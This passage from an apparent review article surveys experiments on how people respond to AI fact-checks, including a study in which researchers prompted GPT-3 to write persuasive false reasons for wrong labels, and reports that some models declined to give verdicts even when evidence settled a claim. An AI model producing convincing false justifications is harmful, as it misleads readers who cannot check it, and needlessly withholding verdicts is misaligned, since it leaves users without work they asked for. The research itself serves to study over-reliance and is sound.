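GPT-3.5, without a search engine, labelled 90% of the false headlines as false but only 15% of the true ones as true. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, which were more recent than the false ones. *Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 reanalysis, puts its accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as an error.

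The human checks mainly raised belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT was good at judging the false headlines, where even the human checks made little difference, but gave a clear, correct answer on only three of the true headlines, where the human checks helped.

The comparison with human checks was also uneven. One of the researchers wrote the checks, and each gave a clear, correct verdict before commenting on the publisher's reputation. The team added this group at reviewers' request and tested it about a year after the others. The 18-point gain shows that clear, correct checks can help, but not that people respond badly to an explanation because a machine wrote it.

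The evidence about false justifications comes from the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false. Belief in them fell by 12.8 points (confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). Belief in the two false headlines for which ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because readers took a phrase such as "It is possible that" as partial support. Two headlines are too few to show a general pattern.

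Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers. People were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labelled false when they chose to look than when they chose not to. The answers probably didn't cause this. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have looked after making up their minds, for example to confirm what they already believed.

### A wrong label with and without reasons

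*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing a classifier's label alone with a language model's label and reasons. In the study, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false". Others saw the same kind of label followed by "because" and an explanation from GPT-3. All participants received a mixture of correct and incorrect feedback.

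The coefficients in the paper's regression give these average ratings:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Right label with reasons | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label with reasons | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

Most of the effect came from the label rather than the reasons given for it. Changing the label from right to wrong raised the believability rating of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered that of true ones by 1.01. Adding reasons to a wrong label moved each rating a further 0.25 points in the same direction, which was enough to make people rate false headlines as slightly more believable than true ones.

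Danry and colleagues give larger figures for the effect of the reasons, 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. These are interaction terms, which must be added to other coefficients to give the change in ratings. The reasons do affect the ratings, but less than 0.72 suggests.

When 610 people rated trivia statements, adding a reason to the label had no significant further effect. With only a wrong label, they rated false statements higher on average (3.48) than true ones (2.43). One plausible explanation is that people had weaker opinions about trivia than about the news, so the label alone was enough to persuade them. On unfamiliar subjects, a wrong classifier could therefore mislead people about as badly as a wrong language model.

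The paper's title refers to a different comparison, which was not part of the preregistered plan. People changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. People who already lean towards the right answer have little to revise when an honest explanation agrees with them, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the deceptive explanations were better written.

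Invalid logic made false explanations less persuasive only for false headlines. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if its statements, even if true, would not establish the label. False headlines received an average rating of about 2.58 when a wrong label came with valid reasons, about 2.35 when it came with invalid reasons, and 2.39 when it came alone, so the invalid reasons seem to have added nothing. They did not undo the label's effect, although the paper's discussion implies that they did. Invalid reasons lowered belief in true headlines as much as valid ones did, and logic made no significant difference for trivia. These results only weakly support Danry and colleagues' recommendation to teach people to spot logical flaws.

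Other expected defences also failed. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist a tempting first answer, were no less affected. The paper describes people who considered themselves knowledgeable as more susceptible to false reasons about false headlines. However, its coefficients add up to a slope close to zero, so it would be more accurate to say that self-rated knowledge did not protect people.

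### Deliberate and accidental errors

Danry and colleagues deliberately generated false reasons by having GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because" for a false headline. The result should carry over to ordinary mistakes to some extent, because readers can't see whether an error was deliberate, and the process is similar when a model produces a wrong verdict first and then a justification for it.

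Ordinary chatbot mistakes could be less harmful than these deceptive explanations for two reasons. The researchers generated five explanations per headline, ranked them automatically for relevance and lack of repetition, and checked the best ones by hand, whereas a chatbot's unedited answer can be muddled or contradict itself, as with Hughes's burial. Ordinary mistakes may also come with a hedge that warns the reader.

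Other differences could make a model's accidental errors more misleading than the wrong labels in the experiment. Models tend to fail on obscure or tricky claims, where readers are also less likely to know the answer, while Danry and colleagues could attach a wrong label to any headline, including one that many people recognised. Newer models also write better than GPT-3.

People followed accidental errors in both Si's and DeVerna's experiments, but neither experiment had a group that saw the verdict without the reasons. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) included such a group. In that study, 208 people saw eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5 14B, a medium-sized open model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or decide that more research was needed. Those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score used 35.5% of the wrong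 verdicts, and those who also saw reasons used 39.5%.

The difference is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect like the one Danry and colleagues found. Participants could also click to open the underlying evidence, and nearly all did so at least once. That probably explains why they rejected most of the wrong verdicts, unlike Si's readers, who had only ChatGPT's explanation. A verdict that looks certain can mislead people even without any reasoning. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters relied too much on a model's judgement both when it came with evidence and reasoning and when it came with a confidence score.

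### Newer models with a search engine

Models that can search the web have produced clearer benefits, because they are right more often. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two studies in which 705 Americans discussed recent political headlines with chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One chatbot searched left-leaning news sites and the other right-leaning ones, and each was instructed to argue from the matching point of view. Participants used both chatbots in one study and chose one in the other. The chatbots' verdicts were right for 80% to 91% of the headlines, depending on the chatbot and the study.

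Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. The average changes were:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Used both chatbots | Chose one chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

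A wrong verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a right verdict increased it. For false headlines, wrong verdicts had a smaller effect than right ones. The chatbot's politics mattered little. People moved towards its verdict even when they saw it as politically opposed to them, although a politically distant chatbot was somewhat less effective at raising trust in true headlines that didn't suit the participant's politics.

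These results are compatible with DeVerna's. GPT-5.1 confirmed at least 80% of the true headlines, while GPT-3.5 had confirmed 15%, so people had far more correct information to follow. But a flat "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas GPT-3.5's longer expressions of uncertainty had raised belief in them. The difference in wording may explain this, though DeVerna's result came from only two headlines.

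The design makes GPT-5.1 look better than it might in ordinary use. The researchers instructed it to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and they had taken all the false headlines from such sites. Nobody rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so part of the change in ratings could come from thinking about a headline again. The experiment also had no group that saw verdicts without explanations.

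Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from language models made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

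On 100 posts that professionals had checked, Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The professionals agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so some of these disagreements are not errors by the chatbots. But in 13.6% of cases, one chatbot rated a post true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) also found a net benefit in an experiment. Participants who received personalised replies from a language model moved their ratings towards the truth by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group. Such averages include any people who received bad answers, so a tool can improve beliefs overall while making some of them worse.

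### After a month with an assistant

Regular use of chatbots might also affect how well people judge claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study at the MIT Media Lab, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

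Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the decline was on fake items. People also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often as the weeks went on.

These results don't establish that the chatbot damaged people's skills. The unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people may have been tired or bored. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but that difference could be due to chance. As Rani and colleagues acknowledge, no group did the same task without a chatbot, so accuracy might have fallen anyway. Their finding that people learned no lasting skill is better supported than any claim of lasting harm.

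The study also couldn't measure the effect of false justifications, because the researchers had first removed the six items, out of 55, that the chatbot misjudged. It is still indirectly relevant, because if people do become less able to recognise fakes while relying on an assistant, they will also be less able to notice when the assistant is wrong.

### How the net effect depends on the error rate

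Si's figures make it possible to estimate when explanations help more than they harm. Let e be the share of claims on which the model's verdict is wrong. A reader's expected accuracy is then

with explanations: 0.87(1 − e) + 0.35e = 0.87 − 0.52e

with passages: 0.79(1 − e) + 0.54e = 0.79 − 0.25e

with neither: 0.61(1 − e) + 0.49e = 0.61 − 0.12e

Compared with no help, an explanation adds 26 points when it is right and costs 14 when it is wrong. The two effects balance when e is 0.26/0.40, or 65%. Compared with passages, it adds only 8 points when right and costs 19 when wrong, so the balance is at 0.08/0.27, or about 30%. The following table gives expected accuracy at several error rates, along with the score from copying the model's verdict every time:

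| Model's error rate | No help | Passages | Explanations | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 10% | 60% | 77% | 82% | 90% |
| 22% (ChatGPT in the experiment) | 58% | 74% | 76% | 78% |
| 30% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 61% | 50% |
| 65% | 53% | 63% | 53% | 35% |

Even a fairly poor model is better than no help on claims as hard as these. Replacing the passages with explanations is justified only if the model is right at least 70% of the time. Readers improve on the model's own verdicts only if the model is wrong more than 27% of the time. Below that rate, they lose more by rejecting right verdicts than they gain by catching wrong ones.

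The calculation assumes that readers would treat a better model's explanations as they treated ChatGPT's. They might trust the better model more, and its remaining errors might be more convincing. In the worst case, readers would accept every wrong explanation, and their accuracy when the explanation is wrong would fall from 0.35 to 0. Explanations would then beat passages only at error rates below about 13%, and beat no help only below about 35%. Explanations from a model that is wrong 5% of the time would still beat both.

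The thresholds would be stricter for claims that people can judge well by themselves, because correct explanations would then improve their accuracy less and wrong ones could reduce it more. Si's readers were barely better than chance without help, but people probably judge everyday claims better than that.

Danry's ratings allow a similar estimate for adding reasons to a bare label. Reasons widened the difference between the ratings of true and false headlines by 0.22 points when the label was right, and narrowed it by 0.50 when the label was wrong. The gain outweighs the loss if the label is wrong less than about 31% of the time (0.22/0.72). The margin of error is wide, and the false reasons were hand-picked, but the estimate suggests that a language model's reasons can be worth having even if some are false, as long as its verdicts are mostly right.

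Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on AVeriTeC was 13% with hand-picked evidence, which is well within the range where explanations help. With keyword search it was 62%, close to the rate at which Si's readers would have done as well with no help. The comparison is loose because AVeriTeC has more than two verdicts, and a wrong "not enough information" probably misleads people less than a confident but wrong "refuted".

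Even models with high average accuracy can give many people false beliefs. If Grok and Perplexity had been wrong on only 5% of the 1.67 million requests on X, they would have given about 84,000 wrong answers that anyone reading the threads could have seen. People who judge a claim by themselves make different mistakes, which may partly cancel out, but most of them may make the same mistake if they all read the same wrong justification.

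## Which ways of presenting a verdict help people catch errors?

People have accepted wrong answers less often when shown either links to real sources or arguments both for and against the answer. General warnings that AI can make mistakes have made little difference. Even with the better formats, people in the two main experiments accepted between 47% and 68% of the wrong answers.

### Trust is not the same as appropriate reliance

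People rely on a system appropriately if they accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured this by having 400 people answer questions alone, see advice from GPT-4o, and answer again. They counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. If r is the share of helpful advice that people adopt, and w the share of unhelpful advice that they adopt, then

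appropriate reliance ratio = r / w

A ratio of 1 means that people adopt bad advice as often as good advice. The ratio can be misleading because it ignores how much good advice people don't adopt. In an invented example, someone who adopts 10% of the good advice and 2% of the bad advice has a ratio of 5. Someone who adopts 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad advice has a ratio of only 3, but benefits far more from the advice. The difference r − w, which works like discernment, is 8 percentage points for the first person and 60 for the second.

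Asking people how much they trust an answer is easier, but it doesn't measure whether they rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans to rate how well answers to trivia questions were justified. The average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for explanations of right answers and 5.51 for explanations of wrong ones. People were also slightly more confident in their own final answer after reading an explanation of a wrong answer (5.47) than of a right one (5.26).

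Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether a format helps people catch errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, cites an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than using conventional search, even when their decisions were less accurate. A company that chose a format by its satisfaction scores could easily pick one that misleads its users.

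### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared five formats in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not check the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person saw eight problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of them correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

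A different group of 25 people saw each format. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation of up to 250 words, arguing that the answer was right. A third saw arguments for and against the answer, up to 250 words each. A fourth saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it had generated before answering), and a fifth saw a short summary of that trace.

The main measure was

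false trust = wrong answers judged right / all answers judged right

The results, in per cent, were:

| Format | Answers judged right | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3 | 47.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0 | 43.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| For and against | 57.3 | 40.9 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
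| Reasoning trace | 64.5 | 41.9 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5 | 43.6 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |

The acceptance rates follow from the first two columns. For example, the answer-only group accepted 57.3% of all answers as right, and 47.3% of those were wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so the group accepted 0.573 × 0.473 / 0.5, or 54.2%, of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues' figures show that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although the paper calls them "persuasive but not informative" and concludes that only the two-sided format, which gives arguments for and against, helped. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by about 14, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 6 points to 16. With the full reasoning trace the gap was 21 points,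 the same as with the two-sided format.

Palod and colleagues also report in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their results the answer-only group had the highest false trust. They attribute that group's result to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same population. If people who knew equally little did better with an explanation, the explanation probably helped them.

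People seemed to accept the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides, but this is uncertain because each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. The difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points if every judgement is treated as independent. The two-sided text could also be twice as long, so some of the benefit may have come from people spending more time on the problem.

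Readers' impressions were again a poor guide. They found 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of its actual reasoning traces, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the explanations afterwards. When readers found a trace helpful, they judged the answer to be right 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found a trace unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Confusing traces often came with wrong answers, so confusion was a useful sign of an error.

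The results may not carry over to news claims. One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the model correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2. A reader who knows some calculus can check whether the model made that mistake. The case against a news claim is more likely to cite other facts, which the reader can't check from the text. Still, arguments for both sides also reduced over-reliance in Si and colleagues' experiment with factual claims, although people rejected more of the correct verdicts.

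### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the error and answered correctly.

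The researchers then tested sources and explanations on the 308 Americans. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got them right. A fictional assistant called Theta gave an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to real web pages, some with both and some with neither. People accepted these shares of Theta's answers:

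| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the questions were chosen to have surprising answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Explanations raised acceptance of both, but more so for right answers, as in Palod's study. The improvement with sources is statistically significant, but the smaller improvement with explanations could easily be chance.

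Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When the answer they were shown was wrong, people got the question right 37.0% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links don't necessarily explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

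Some people judged answers by whether they had links, without opening them. In their comments, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. That rule worked no better than chance in this experiment, since right and wrong answers were equally likely to have links. The rule would be dangerous with a model that invents references or cites pages that don't support its verdict.

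Some readers also become more wary when an explanation contradicts itself. Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so the difference may be because those questions were easier. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, which would help the many readers who miss them but would not help with false explanations that are consistent.

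### Showing how sure the model is

A model often has some internal information about whether its answer is right, but its prose doesn't convey it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap in experiments with 301 people. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

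Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the errors.

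AUC, the measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People were more confident in an answer when its wording expressed more certainty or its explanation was longer. Longer explanations didn't help them recognise errors, though. Their AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and a statement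 of certainty.

The wording in these experiments was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of linking them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and across all the multiple-choice experiments they agreed with the model 82% of the time.

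That problem is less serious for fact-checking because Steyvers's participants had to pick an answer, whereas someone who reads "I am not sure this claim is false" can withhold judgment, check other sources or decide not to share the claim.

The wording also has to reflect a signal that helps separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The smaller Qwen3 models stated high confidence in their wrong verdicts, so passing that confidence on to readers would make things worse. Even a well-calibrated signal separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would also require withholding more than half of its right answers.

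*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people accept fewer wrong answers when a model's answer includes "I'm not sure, but...", though the size of the effect depends on the exact wording of the doubt.

Colour works less well than words for helping people catch errors. Bo and colleagues highlighted words in GPT-4o's advice that the model had given a low probability, using pink below about 61% and red below about 37%. The highlighting led people to reject more of the wrong advice on logic questions from the US law-school admission test, but it also made them less willing to adopt good advice in full when estimating the number of beans in a jar. Of the three interventions in the study, highlighting had the least effect on reliance. One likely reason is that the model may give a word a low probability simply because it could have phrased the same point another way.

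### Warnings and training

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between a warning's effects on whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Most of the studies they review measured only whether people acted on the answer. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how often medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

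People can become more distrustful of AI in general and still believe a particular falsehood. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Most participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. In the second experiment, the article cited invented experts and statistics. Some people first read a text explaining that AI can be biased and make up evidence. This text lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views in either experiment. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, tested only in the first experiment, changed neither trust in AI-generated information nor the article's influence.

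A 77-word correction after the article did reduce its influence. The correction summarised the main criticisms of the theory and explained that fact-checkers had found the evidence misleading. People who received both the text about AI and the correction held about the same views as people who had never read the article.

The text about AI may still have helped a little. In the second experiment, its effect was about two thirds as large as the correction's, and the difference was not significant. In automated fact-checking, the correction is also practical only when someone already knows that the justification is false.

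Bo and colleagues got a better result by adding a one-sentence disclaimer that reminded people to verify GPT-4o's advice. The appropriate reliance ratio rose significantly on the logic questions but did not rise on the bean-counting task. The other two interventions didn't raise it significantly on either task. One success among several comparisons is weak evidence, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

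Telling people to be suspicious can backfire. The German research centre TRR 318 describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Doubt helps only if people can direct it at the wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in specific information, citing a study in which descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three tasks.

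Short lessons have the same weakness as general warnings. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some high-school students read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text didn't reduce this. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, students who had read the text ignored more of the correct suggestions.

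Other training has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

Paying people for accuracy helps only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Among people given the model's advice, rewards for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without any AI got 27% right.

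### The cost in time and missed right answers

Formats that protect people from wrong answers usually take longer to use or lead them to reject more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Kim's experiment had a model that was wrong half the time, but its acceptance rates also give an estimate for a model that is wrong on one question in ten:

| What came with the answer | Average time per question | Accuracy if half the answers are wrong | Accuracy if one in ten is wrong |
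|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 seconds | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 64 seconds | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 79 seconds | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 82 seconds | 52% | 74% |

Sources alone do best if the model is wrong more than about 43% of the time. If it is wrong less often, an explanation with sources does better. Like the estimates from Si's figures, this assumes that people would treat a more accurate model the same way. That is plausible at first, because Kim's participants never learned how accurate Theta was.

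Links add about 20 seconds per question on average, including when people ignore them. Questions where people opened a link took 2.1 minutes, about twice as long as those where they didn't. That much time is reasonable for a journalist checking one claim, but few people will spend it on every post they read.

Arguments for and against can double the amount of text. By the same calculation, they work better than a one-sided explanation only if the model is wrong more than about 36% of the time on Palod's figures, or 40% on Si's. With a more accurate model, the two-sided format would add more rejections of right answers than of wrong ones. It would then be worth using only if accepting a wrong verdict does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would for a newsroom about to accuse a politician of lying.

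Bo and colleagues tested advice from GPT-4o that gave the argument or the steps of the calculation but left people to work out the final answer themselves. People became better at rejecting bad advice on both tasks, but they took significantly longer, and in the bean-counting task they also followed less of the good advice. A sentence stating the model's confidence is much quicker to read. In Steyvers's experiments, such a sentence was typically nine words long, compared with 115 words for GPT-3.5's long explanations.

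## What makes the verdicts and justifications more accurate?

Searching for evidence can improve both a verdict and its justification if the search finds relevant and reliable pages. Researchers have also improved verdicts by training specialised verifiers, fine-tuning language models and combining different kinds of judge. They have rarely measured whether these methods make the justifications more accurate.

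### Better evidence

Search helps by supplying facts that a model never learned or recalls wrongly. The quality of the results matters a lot, as the gain of 14 to 22 points from hand-picked evidence in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* suggests. On AVeriTeC, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse with poor search results than with no evidence, probably in part because an irrelevant page can lead a model to answer "not enough information" about a claim it would have judged correctly from memory.

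False pages can do even more damage. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks for research agents, which are language models that run their own searches. In each task, a false answer was easy to find, but the agent had to piece together several records to find the true one. It got 12 tasks right. When a report that stated the truth directly replaced one of the indirect sources, the agent got 63 right. When it was given all the records and didn't have to search, it got all 100 right, and it still got 91 right when the false answer was added. The agent could therefore reason from the evidence, but it searched less thoroughly when a direct false answer was available.

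A good search can make up for a small model. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system built on Qwen3 4B that plans its searches, summarises the web pages it finds, searches again if necessary, and then gives a verdict. It got 76.4% of AVeriTeC claims right, more than earlier systems built on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. AVeriTeC's claims are years old, so some of the gain may come from the live search finding later articles that settle them.

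More searching adds little when the evidence is easy to find. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Four other, more elaborate methods made two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy. The remaining errors arose after the search. All ten models tested as judges sometimes declined to give a verdict even when the evidence settled the claim. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) concludes that accuracy also depends on how the evidence is organised in the prompt.

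Good evidence should make justifications more accurate as well, because a model doesn't need to recall a date that the evidence contains. But the model can still make bad inferences. ChatGPT had Wikipedia passages when it argued that several spacecraft had visited Neptune. Newer models also add statements that their source doesn't support. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, which tests how well models summarise a given document. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a hallucination rate of 5.6%. The latest models of four leading developers, including OpenAI, all did worse, with rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

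### Training a small verifier on synthetic examples

Specialised verifiers exist largely to catch such unsupported statements. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) wanted a small model that could handle sentences combining several facts. One of their examples is a summary which says that airlines blame delays on weather and labour problems, and that experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert rejects the labour excuse but accepts the weather one. The summary is therefore partly unsupported, but a model that matches words will probably accept it.

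Existing training data had few errors of this kind, so Tang and colleagues generated them. One of their two methods starts with a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. To take an invented example, "Maria is older than Tom" could become "Maria was born in 1960" and "Tom was born in 1970".
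3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one sentence missing, such as Tom's year of birth. If a check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information doesn't establish the fact, the document becomes an example of one that doesn't support the claim.
5. The facts are recombined into shorter claims. A document without Tom's year of birth can still support a claim about Maria's job.

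The same claim can therefore appear with either label, depending on the document, so a model can't learn the answer from the claim's wording.

The other method starts with real documents, because documents written by GPT-4 may differ from those a verifier will be used to check claims against. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. A program then deletes sentences from the text one at a time, and an automatic check determines whether the remaining text still supports the summary.

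Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck by fine-tuning Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from an entailment dataset called ANLI. MiniCheck averaged 74.7 in balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The same Flan-T5 model trained on ANLI alone scored 61.4, so most of the improvement probably came from the synthetic examples.

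MiniCheck makes verdicts more accurate but doesn't explain them. Developers can use it to improve justifications by running it on each sentence a language model writes and removing any that it marks as unsupported. This should catch many invented facts, but it may miss bad inferences.

MiniCheck also does worse on unfamiliar material. *PremiseCheck* (2026) reports that a later version with 7 billion parameters had an AUC below 0.6 (guessing gives 0.5) at detecting factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. More synthetic data can help with a new subject. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that further training on synthetic financial claims raised the 7B version's F1 score from 67.3 to 86.4 on data of the same kind, with smaller gains on two other financial datasets, from 59.7 to 70.5 and from 53.1 to 60.7.

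### Claims that need several steps

MiniCheck was trained on the assumption that a single document is enough to check a claim. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck on claims that draw on several documents. To create these claims, they used Llama 3.1 405B. The model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as that computers can execute programs. It then writes a related question, such as what a computer program is, and answers it from another article. It repeats this to build a list of facts with their sources, then writes a claim based on the list. Removing some of the sources or changing a detail makes the claim unsupported.

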